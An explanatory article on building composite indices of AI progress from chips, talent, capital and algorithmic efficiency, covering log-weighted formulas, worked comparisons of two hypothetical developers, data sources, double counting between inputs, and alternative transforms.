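# Composite indices of AI progress built from chips, talent, capital and algorithmic efficiency

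## What is a composite index of AI progress?

A composite index is one number computed from several separately measured quantities by a stated rule. Governments and international bodies publish such indices for subjects that no single measurement covers, such as competitiveness and sustainable development. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) cites a review that counted more than 160 of them. A composite index of AI progress applies this method to the development of artificial intelligence. The four-input version combines chips (the computing power of the AI processors available to a developer or country), talent (the number of AI researchers and engineers, adjusted for skill where the data allow it), capital (money invested in AI) and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model to a fixed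 level of capability, relative to a base year).

Forecasters and governments want a single figure for how fast a company or country is advancing in AI. But chips are measured in operations per second, talent in people, capital in dollars, and algorithmic efficiency as a ratio. These quantities can't be added directly, because a sum of two thousand engineers and three billion dollars has no meaning.

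There is demand for such figures. Four US senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, for a way to evaluate American competitiveness in AI against other nations. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds with a method analysts can use to build their own assessment. The evaluation organisation METR worked inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders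 can check little of this. Anthropic's own publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, presents three separate measurements (how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing) and does not combine them into a total.

Statisticians have long disagreed about whether to combine indicators into a single figure. The OECD handbook quotes a description of two camps, aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators believe that a summary figure captures something real and attracts policymakers' attention. Non-aggregators prefer to present a well-chosen set of indicators without combining them, because they regard the weights in any total as arbitrary. An explicit formula does not resolve this disagreement, but it lets critics see the weights.

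### Inputs and outputs, stocks and flows

The four-input index is an input index, which means it measures what goes into AI development. An output index measures what AI systems can do, usually from their scores on standard tests, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. GAO makes nearly the same distinction between "drivers", the conditions that cause or enable an outcome, and "signals", which show progress towards it. Investment in research is a driver, while patents and publications are signals.

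Whether a measure counts as an input or an output depends on the question being asked. GAO notes that the number of AI researchers can count as a driver of research and development or as a signal of the state of the workforce. Algorithmic efficiency can also be either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple version of the measure uses the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at its basic task of predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency rose 700-fold. In the paper's economic model, research effort produces algorithmic efficiency, which combines with training compute to produce capability. Efficiency is therefore both an output of the laboratory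 and an input to the next AI model. A four-input index treats it as an input, which is defensible, but efficiency is then partly a result of the other three inputs.

Economists also separate stocks from flows. A stock is the amount accumulated by a given date, and a flow is the amount added or removed over a period. The processors in a company's data centres and the researchers on its payroll are stocks, while this year's processor purchases, hires and departures are flows. The level of algorithmic efficiency is also a stock, which each year's discoveries raise. Capital can be measured as a flow, by counting one year's investment, or as a stock, by adding up investment over many years.

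In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) convert US investment in computing into a stock of computing power. They multiplied each year's spending by the computing speed a dollar then bought, added up the years and subtracted depreciation. They call the result "capital" in the economist's sense of productive equipment, so it refers to computing power, not money. Nearly all the growth in this stock came from the falling price of computing, while spending changed much less, so tracking dollars alone would have missed most of the growth.

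An index that combines a stock of chips with a single year's investment mixes a quantity built up over time with one that can change much faster. If a developer stopped buying chips, its investment for the year would fall sharply, but the chips it already had would keep working. Its score would drop immediately, well before it lost much of its ability to train models.

### Logarithms and elasticity

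The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach it. The logarithm of 8 is 3, because 1 doubles to 2, then to 4, then to 8. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of one half is −1. Numbers between powers of two have fractional logarithms. For example, the logarithm of 3 is about 1.58.

Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal steps. Going from 1 to 2 raises the logarithm by the same amount as going from 4 to 8, though the second increase is four times as large. This suits quantities that grow by multiplication, as computing power does. A logarithmic scale also assumes that each further unit adds less than the one before. The United Nations deliberately made that assumption in its Technology Achievement Index, which the OECD handbook uses as a teaching example. The index measures telephones and electricity on a logarithmic scale because both matter most in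 the early stages of technological advance.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If output equals an input raised to the power 0.2, the elasticity is 0.2 at every level of the input.

Douglas and Verstyuk give computing an elasticity of 0.2 in the production of AI research. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten. With the number of researchers held fixed, an elasticity of 0.2 means that this increase doubles research output, since 32 to the power 0.2 is 2. AI papers and patents have in fact doubled about every ten years over the long run. This calculation fits less well for measures built on machine-learning benchmarks, which doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that computing for AI grew much faster in recent years than their series for the whole computing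 sector implies.

### The formula

Write $x_i$ for the amount of input $i$, $b_i$ for its base value and $w_i$ for its weight. The index is

$$I = \sum_i w_i \log_2\left(\frac{x_i}{b_i}\right).$$

Dividing by the base value removes the units, so that dollars and people both become plain multiples. The logarithm turns the multiples into doublings. The weight fixes how much a doubling of each input counts, and the sum runs over all the inputs. Undoing the logarithm gives an equivalent form:

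$$2^I = \prod_i \left(\frac{x_i}{b_i}\right)^{w_i}.$$

Economists call a product like this, with each input raised to a fixed power, a Cobb-Douglas function. The weights are the exponents, and each exponent is an elasticity, so with a weight of 0.4 on chips, one percent more chips raises $2^I$ by about 0.4 percent. This follows from how the index is defined. It would take a great deal of evidence to show that one percent more chips also raises the *capability of AI systems* by 0.4 percent.

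The designer of an index has to make five choices before the formula yields a number. The first is which inputs to include. Data and electricity are obvious candidates to add, and capital is one to remove, since money affects AI mostly through what it buys. The second is the base, which can be one developer in one year or an average over many. Changing it shifts every score by the same amount, so the gaps between scores stay the same. The third is the transform, which need not be a logarithm. The fourth is the weights, which are open to dispute for the reason the non-aggregators give. The fifth is whether to add the inputs together, which lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. With weights of 0.4 on chips and 0.2 on talent, a developer that loses half its chips can regain its old score by quadrupling its staff, even if the new staff have nothing to do. GAO points out that other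 rules require a minimum on every indicator.

The four-input index has no standard version. Its formula is a general construction, and the published measures related to it all differ from it in some way. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira) describes nine efforts, mostly national scorecards that average or weight dozens of indicators, and none of them uses the formula. *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) is closer, with funding, human capital, computing power and algorithms among its eight components, but it rescales each component between the lowest and highest country and doesn't take logarithms. Douglas and Verstyuk do take logarithms, but of only two inputs, computing and researchers.

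Another related measure is effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is the core input of *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so effective compute is the same formula with two inputs and a weight of 1 on each. *GATE* also claims that few factors are as predictive as software-adjusted compute for forecasting AI progress at scale, which is an argument against using four inputs. If that is right, talent and capital are worth including only where they carry information about the future that chips and efficiency do not yet show, as a hiring spree or a large funding round might.

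### Two developers compared

Suppose an index compares two hypothetical developers, A and B, and measures each input as a multiple of a common base of 1. A has more chips and capital, while B has more talent and better algorithms. The index gives chips a weight of 0.4 and gives talent, capital and algorithmic efficiency 0.2 each.

| Input | Weight | A: multiple of base | A: doublings | A: weighted | B: multiple of base | B: doublings | B: weighted |
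|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.4 | 8 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Talent | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Capital | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| **Index** | **1.0** | | | **2.0** | | | **1.4** |

A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.4. Because the weights sum to 1, a developer with four times the base amount of every input, or two doublings, would score 2.0. A score of 1.4 corresponds to about 2.6 times the base. The gap of 0.6 is six tenths of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.52, so B would match A's score if it increased all four inputs by 52 percent. B could also match it by multiplying its chips alone by 2.8 or its staff alone by eight.

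Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the gap does not mean that A is 43 percent ahead, although 2.0 is 43 percent more than 1.4. If every base value were halved, the scores would become 3.0 and 2.4, which leaves the gap at 0.6 but lowers the ratio to 1.25. The gap is also not a lead in months, since no quantity in the table involves time, and it does not show that A's models are better at anything.

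Chips put A ahead by 0.8 and capital by 0.2, while talent and efficiency each put it behind by 0.2. Without chips, B would lead, so A's lead depends on the estimate of its chip stock. If A's real stock were 4 and an analyst had overestimated it by a factor of two, A's true score would be 1.6 and the gap would shrink by two thirds. GAO advises analysts to look at broad trends and large differences, because small differences can reflect only data limitations or the margin of error.

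### Three uses

People want such an index to rank actors, track change and project future progress, and each use requires more of the index than the one before.

Ranking actors is the least demanding use of a composite index. It requires figures for every actor from about the same date and on the same definitions, but only the order of the scores matters, so the choice of base does not affect the result. An analyst can even leave the weights partly open if all the weights that seem reasonable give the same order.

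Tracking also uses the size of the differences. Suppose that over a year B doubles its chips and its algorithmic efficiency while its other inputs stay the same. Its index rises by 0.4 plus 0.2 and reaches 2.0, where A was. The yearly change in the index is a weighted sum of growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues use a closely related measure for the growth of a laboratory's research effort. They average the growth of its researchers, its experimental computing and the computing that runs its AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. They did not know the shares, but for their calibration they assumed that researchers and experimental computing were both roughly tripling each year and that the third item was still a small part of the budget. The average was therefore also roughly a tripling, however spending was split between the first two. When inputs grow at different rates,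 as B's do, the average depends on the shares.

Tracking progress also requires data from earlier years that were measured in the same way or can be reconstructed. GAO warns that unreliable or missing historical data can rule out a meaningful analysis. Revising the weights or a definition partway through the series changes the score even when nothing in AI development has changed.

Projection needs all of this and also a theory of how inputs translate into capability. If A doubles its chips every year and changes nothing else, its index will be 3.2 in three years, but a forecaster needs the theory to predict what A's models will be able to do by then. The theory also has to hold at input levels that nobody has reached. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to shift as one ingredient or another becomes the bottleneck. Measured capability has not grown at a steady rate either. Epoch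 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, and that several different curves fit any one of them well.

The choice of weights can greatly affect a composite index. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a weight times the logarithm of training compute, plus a constant gain each year. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 20-fold a year, with a 95 percent range from 7 to 40, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use threefold in their calibration. The paper notes that compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes it hard to tell which contributed more. This matters little for forecasting while both keep growing as before. Once chip progress slows and algorithmic progress does not, two indices with different weights will give different forecasts,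 even if they matched the past equally well.

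## How are the four inputs measured, and where do they overlap?

Analysts who agree on every weight can still reach different scores, because each input has several published measures that grow at different rates. Chips have the best data. Figures for talent and capital are patchy, and estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by more than a factor of ten. Even with better data, an index that adds up all four inputs would count some resources more than once, because money buys chips and pays staff, and both are used to produce better algorithms.

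### Chips

A count of processors is a poor measure of computing power because newer processors do far more work. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, the AI processors that Google designs, than in the quarter before, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI inputs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that between 2019 and 2025 the number of chips in leading machines grew 1.6-fold each year, as did the performance per chip. A chip count would have missed half of the resulting growth in computing power, measured on a logarithmic scale.

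Analysts therefore convert every chip into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is the Nvidia processor that AI developers used most widely in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The peak comes from a specification sheet, and performance in real use can differ. The database also counts chips on delivery, which may be some time before they are used. It does not subtract retired chips, though recent sales are so large that retirements probably matter little. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90 percent interval is about twice the bottom, and an error of that size would erase most of A's lead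 over B.

The total stock of chips and the yearly additions to it grow at different rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. The stock has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown only 2.5 times a year since 2024. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the stock's long-run average still includes that surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. At a weight of 0.4, chips add 0.69 points a year to a world index if the analyst uses the stock's long-run growth, or 0.53 with sales growth.

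Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses another sensible alternative to operations per second, comparing chips by how well they run AI agents. Running a trained model, called inference, depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. By Li's measure, capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year (0.88 points), while 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold (0.55 points). Operations are the better choice for an index about training, but the case for Li's measure gets stronger as AI agents do more of the research.

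The relevant measure for an individual developer is the computing it uses, which can be very different from what it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use by five leading laboratories from disclosures about electrical power, financial filings and analyses of data centres.

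| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's median is less than 0.06 index points above Google DeepMind's. DeepMind's interval is more than half a point wide, so nobody can rank the two on these data. Growth over time is much clearer. OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, too large an increase for any plausible error to account for all of it.

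Much of this computing does not train new models. OpenAI split its 2025 total roughly evenly between research and serving users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, which produce released models, and the other 90 percent to experiments. If that split still held in 2025, final runs took about 5 percent of all the computing OpenAI used. A chip figure therefore mostly measures the capacity to experiment and serve customers.

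Countries are easier to tell apart than the top laboratories. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 percent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These figures come from customs records and estimates of domestic production. The ratio of about seven to one corresponds to 1.14 points. But a company in one country can rent chips in another, so national totals count chips by location, and their users may be elsewhere.

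### Talent

Talent is usually measured by headcount. Cunningham and colleagues collect two estimates of staff growth, one for frontier laboratories in 2023–2025 and one for Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022–2024. In both, headcount grows two- to threefold a year. With a weight of 0.2, this growth adds 0.20 to 0.32 points a year to the index.

These headcounts include all employees, and a company that sells AI to millions of customers also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. If a laboratory triples its payroll while its research staff only doubles, a headcount overstates its gain by 0.12 points. A headcount also doesn't distinguish a senior researcher from a new graduate. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers listed separately. Until they do, outside analysts can only guess how to adjust for skill.

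National talent figures have a different weakness, because the number of researchers in a country and the number arriving currently point in opposite directions. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017, with a fall of 80 percent in the last year. The number already there is the right measure of present capacity, but the drop in arrivals suggests that capacity could weaken in later years.

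AI tools add a further complication because they change how much each person can do. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa (2026) estimated the effect on a researcher's overall effective output, which more than doubled in every model Kwa tried. The estimate assumes that code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times and people at Anthropic reported about 4 times. They find the size of these gains hard to interpret, although the trend is clearly upward.

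If Kwa is right, a laboratory could gain more than 0.2 points of real research strength without hiring anyone, and a headcount would miss the gain. Multiplying talent by the productivity gain could correct for this, but it would create an overlap, because the AI tools run on chips that the index has already counted. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research computing during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An analyst can count those processors as chips or as extra researchers, but should not do both.

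### Capital

Companies disclose financial figures more readily than staff numbers, especially once they prepare to go public. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares this growth with OpenAI's, which is about threefold a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

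A dollar of 2026 does not buy the same things as a dollar of 2023, so an index has to correct spending for prices. Growth in spending splits into growth in prices and growth in the quantity bought, and the analyst wants the quantity:

$$g_{\text{quantity}} = g_{\text{spending}} - \sum_i s_i\, g_{\text{price},i}.$$

Here each $g$ is a growth rate measured in logarithms, and $s_i$ is the share of the budget that goes to input $i$. Computing gets cheaper quickly but wages do not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no existing price index that fits an AI company's mix of spending on the two.

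The size of the correction depends on how a laboratory splits its budget between computing and wages. Suppose a laboratory doubles its spending in a year in which a dollar comes to buy 30 percent more computing and wages stay flat. It gets 2.6 times as much computing as before if it spends everything on computing, or twice as much labor if it spends everything on wages. With a third of the budget on salaries, roughly the share Cunningham and colleagues cite for the cost of training models, it gets about 2.4 times as much overall. The same doubling of dollars therefore adds between 0.20 and 0.28 points, and laboratories rarely publish the split needed to narrow that range.

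Measuring national investment also requires deciding whose spending to count. Investors put money into a laboratory, the laboratory pays a cloud provider for computing, and the provider buys processors. Adding all three amounts counts the same chips three times. Counting only the last step avoids this, and the sums are very large. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their operations bring in. But those companies also buy hardware for ordinary cloud services, and some of their data centres are abroad. Converting investment into computing power, as Douglas and Verstyuk did, solves the price problem, but in a four-input index the result is only a second estimate of chips.

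### Algorithmic efficiency

To estimate algorithmic efficiency, researchers choose a fixed level of capability, such as a score on a set of benchmarks, and look for the model that reached it with the least training compute. They then repeat the search among later models. Write $C_0$ for the lowest compute in the starting year and $C_t$ for the lowest compute $t$ years later. Efficiency has risen by a factor of $C_0/C_t$, and the average yearly factor is

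$$\left(\frac{C_0}{C_t}\right)^{1/t}.$$

If the first model to reach a given score took 900 units of compute, and a model two years later took 100, algorithmic efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

The arithmetic is easy, but each level of capability usually has only a handful of models with known compute, and a line through so few points can have almost any slope. Epoch AI mentions results as absurd as 30,000-fold a year in a newsletter post. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. If a laboratory was the first to reach a score and used little compute but didn't disclose the amount, the public record starts with a later model that used more, and the subsequent fall in compute looks too steep.

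Other researchers fit one statistical model to all the data, relating capability to compute and release date. This uses more of the evidence but needs more assumptions, and a common one is that every developer has equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate of algorithmic efficiency as much as nine times slower. The assumption is a bigger problem for a composite index, because an estimate that gives every developer the same efficiency cannot show that B has better algorithms than A. To score B at 4 and A at 2, an analyst would need to know how much compute each used to train equally capable models, but Stanford HAI finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the details of their largest training runs.

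Estimates for the whole field fall into a few groups. The table's last column converts each into index points at a weight of 0.2.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 3-fold | 0.32 |
| The whole training process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 0.36 |
| The whole training process, Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold (80 percent interval 2 to 50) | 0.66 (0.20 to 1.13) |
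| Catching up with an existing model | 16- to 60-fold | 0.80 to 1.18 |

Part of the spread comes from what each row includes. In pretraining, the long first phase, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and reason at length, and developers have made some of their largest recent gains there. The threefold estimate leaves out those gains. It is also based on models from 2012 to 2023, and progress may have sped up since. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubled pace it found at Anthropic. If so, something other than training compute is improving faster than before, and a rate from 2023 is too low for 2026.

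Once a strong model exists, other developers can train smaller ones on its outputs, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT for about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A rapid fall in the compute needed to match an existing model matters for judging how soon followers will catch up, but it is weak evidence of how much a leader's new algorithms will improve its own next model.

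Both catch-up figures come from models released between 2023 and 2025. The 16-fold figure is the median across levels of capability, and the figure of about 60-fold is a weighted average. Two models explain part of the higher figure. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for what they could do, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. Leaving out both lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and does not change the median. The spread between levels, from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year, is a bigger problem. The median is the safer summary of such scattered data, but it still deserves little confidence.

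A deeper objection is that much of the gain does not come from algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At tenfold a year, it should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI's post suggests that most of the gain comes from better training data, and some from older inventions that help more as training runs grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, breaks down the gain for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 1/600 as much to train. Its rough estimate is a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the machines, and 8 from better data.

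These factors are guesses, but they show how much the rate depends on definitions. A 600-fold gain over seven years is about 2.5 times a year. Removing cheaper hardware, which belongs under chips or capital, lowers the rate to 1.9, and removing the data lowers it to 1.4. For an index, keeping the data seems right, because a laboratory with better data needs less compute to reach the same capability. The word "algorithmic" is then misleading, and money directly buys a good part of the input. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

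Efficiency also overlaps with chips. Suppose a laboratory runs its processors at 60 percent of their theoretical speed. When it buys many more, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure falls to 40 percent, until its engineers bring it back to 60. The engineers could describe their work as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But a chip count based on peak speed already assumes that the new processors work as well as the old ones, so also counting the 1.5-fold gain as efficiency counts the same improvement twice.

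Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, or the amount of computing an older method would have needed to produce the same model. According to Our World in Data, training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3 times a year since 2010. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and if efficiency grows tenfold, effective compute grows 43-fold. If A and B put the same share of their chips into training, A's effective compute is 16 (8 times 2) and B's is 8 (2 times 4), which puts A one doubling ahead. Much of the measure's appeal is that it does not count money or staff a second time.

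### How money gets more than its weight

The four-input index gives capital a weight of 0.2. If B doubles its budget and, for simplicity, its chips and staff double as well, chips add 0.4 points, talent adds 0.2 and capital adds 0.2. B's score rises from 1.4 to 2.2, overtaking A's. The extra money has therefore added 0.8 points, four times capital's stated weight.

The same result follows from the formula. Let $M$ be the budget, $s_c$ and $s_t$ the shares that go to chips and talent, $p_c$ and $p_t$ their prices, and $E$ algorithmic efficiency, with every base value set to 1. Then

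$$I = 0.4\log_2\frac{s_c M}{p_c} + 0.2\log_2\frac{s_t M}{p_t} + 0.2\log_2 M + 0.2\log_2 E.$$

Collecting the terms in $M$ gives $0.8\log_2 M$, and the remaining terms depend on prices, budget shares and efficiency. If developers face similar prices and divide their budgets in similar ways, the index mainly ranks them by budget. Real stocks do not change in proportion to budgets, because this year's money adds to chips bought in earlier years, but a larger budget still raises the index. The assumption that money goes mostly to these two inputs is also realistic, since computing alone makes up the majority of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

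Efficiency is not independent of the budget either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

The exponents sum to 1, so a laboratory that doubles both its research labour and its research computing doubles the pace at which its software improves. Doubling the computing alone raises the pace by 37 percent. There is some historical support for this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing used to develop each. Among those that used significant resources, the computing required doubled every year. If B's larger budget eventually doubled its efficiency too, money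 would account for the index's entire weight of 1, and the index would otherwise measure only how well each developer spends.

### Removing the overlap

The simplest remedy is to drop capital. Chips, talent and efficiency then have weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which an analyst can rescale to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 so that they sum to 1. A still scores 2.0, B rises to 1.5, and the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.5. A doubled budget that doubles chips and staff still raises the score, by 0.75. But money counts only once it has bought something useful, so a company that overpays for its processors gets no credit for the higher bill. The drawback is that a funding round doesn't affect the index until the money has been spent.

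A second possibility is to keep capital but count only money not yet spent. This counts each dollar only once. If B halves its reserve and uses the cash to double its chips, capital falls by 0.2, chips rise by 0.4, and the score goes up by 0.2. But if B halves its reserve to double its staff, its score does not change, and if it pays in advance for chips that arrive next year, its score falls when it pays, even if the purchase is sensible. Laboratories that rent their computing have also promised much of their future money to cloud providers, and whoever builds the index has to decide whether a promise counts as spending. Reserves may also be a worse guide to next year than orders for chips. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from the case of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

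The most informative remedy is to separate causes from results instead of adding them together. Money pays for chips and talent, research staff and experimental computing improve efficiency, and efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues diagram their models this way, with an elasticity on each arrow. They multiply the elasticities along a path to find its effect, then add the effects of all paths that lead to the same result. A doubling of research computing is then treated as a cause of later efficiency and is not scored a second time.

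Accounting for the overlap requires estimating how strongly each input affects the others, which is difficult. In one calibration, research effort and efficiency each tripled every year, so doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling both research effort and training compute would then eventually quadruple effective compute. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same doublings would raise efficiency more than fourfold and effective compute more than eightfold. Researchers also disagree about how much each cause contributes. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80 percent of Anthropic's current speed-up, as Lorica reports. Tadepalli replies that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more research computing to match, and that allowing for this brings the share due to AI below half.

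Laboratories could settle some of this by publishing how they divide their budgets and computing. Anthropic has begun to do so for its research computing, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers. Without such figures, dropping capital is the best of the three remedies for comparing developers at a single date. Efficiency should then be reported separately from the total, because the public estimates cover the whole field and can't yet be used to distinguish one developer from another.

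## What does a logarithm do to an input?

Once an analyst has a figure for each input, the formula replaces it with its logarithm. That step builds diminishing returns into the index, which means that each further chip adds less to the score than the one before, whatever chips really contribute to AI. The rate at which the gain shrinks follows from the slope of the logarithm:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial x_i} = \frac{w_i}{x_i \ln 2} \approx 1.44\,\frac{w_i}{x_i}.$$

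For a small addition to an input, the gain in score per unit is the weight divided by the input's current level, times a constant that comes from using base 2. Take the base amount of chips as one unit. Developer A has 8 units, and a ninth raises its score by 0.07. Developer B has 2 units, and a third raises its score by 0.23. Doubling its chips would raise either developer's score by the full weight of 0.4.

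Suppose A's chips double every nine months, the recent pace of worldwide sales. Its score then rises in a straight line, by about 0.53 points a year. After three years and four doublings, A has 128 units and its score has risen by 1.6 points, but each added unit has raised the score by less than the one before. In the first nine months A adds 8 units and gains 0.4 points, or 0.05 per unit. In the last nine months it adds 64 units and gains the same 0.4 points, or about 0.006 per unit.

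If A instead added 8 units every nine months, its gains would be 0.40, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.13 points. A reader who saw only the index might think A was slowing down, even though it was buying chips at a constant rate. A straight line on this index means exponential growth in the inputs.

A logarithmic index would show diminishing returns to research even if real returns did not diminish. Real returns may diminish too, for example because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

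### Other transforms

The table shows scores for A and B under five transforms, with the weights unchanged. Scores in different rows are on different scales, so to make the rows comparable, the last two columns show how much B would have to grow to match A, either by multiplying all four inputs by the same factor or by hiring alone.

| Transform of each input $x$ | A | B | Growth B needs in all inputs | Growth B needs in talent alone |
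|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, $x$ | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.71-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Logarithm, $\log_2 x$ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.52-fold | 8-fold |
| Logarithm of one plus the input, $\log_2(1+x)$ | 2.37 | 1.88 | 1.56-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Square root, $\sqrt{x}$ | 2.10 | 1.65 | 1.62-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Curve with a ceiling, $x/(x+4)$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.52-fold | impossible |

A leads in every row. The choice of transform hardly changes the overall distance between the two developers, but it greatly changes what B should do about it. B can catch up by hiring three and a half times as many people if the index uses untransformed levels, but can't catch up through hiring alone if it uses the ceiling.

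The transform can also change the ranking when a developer's inputs are very uneven. Suppose A had 16 units of chips but only half the base amount of everything else. Its untransformed score would rise from 4.8 to 6.7, because chips alone contribute 6.4. Its logarithmic score would fall from 2.0 to 1.0, below B's 1.4.

Another defect of untransformed levels is that the base acts as a hidden weight. If the analyst halves the base for chips, A's chips become 16 and B's become 4, and the gap between their scores grows from 2.0 to 4.4. With logarithms, the gap stays at 0.6. This is a strong practical argument for logarithms, since the base year or base developer is usually arbitrary.

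Logarithms fail at zero, however. A country with no AI chips would score minus infinity, whatever its other strengths. Analysts often avoid this by adding one to the input first. An input of zero then gives $\log_2(1+0)=0$, and for large inputs the added one makes almost no difference. But adding one makes the result depend on the units. A stock of 10,000 chips is 0.01 if counted in millions and 100 if counted in hundreds. Doubling the stock adds 0.014 before weighting in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

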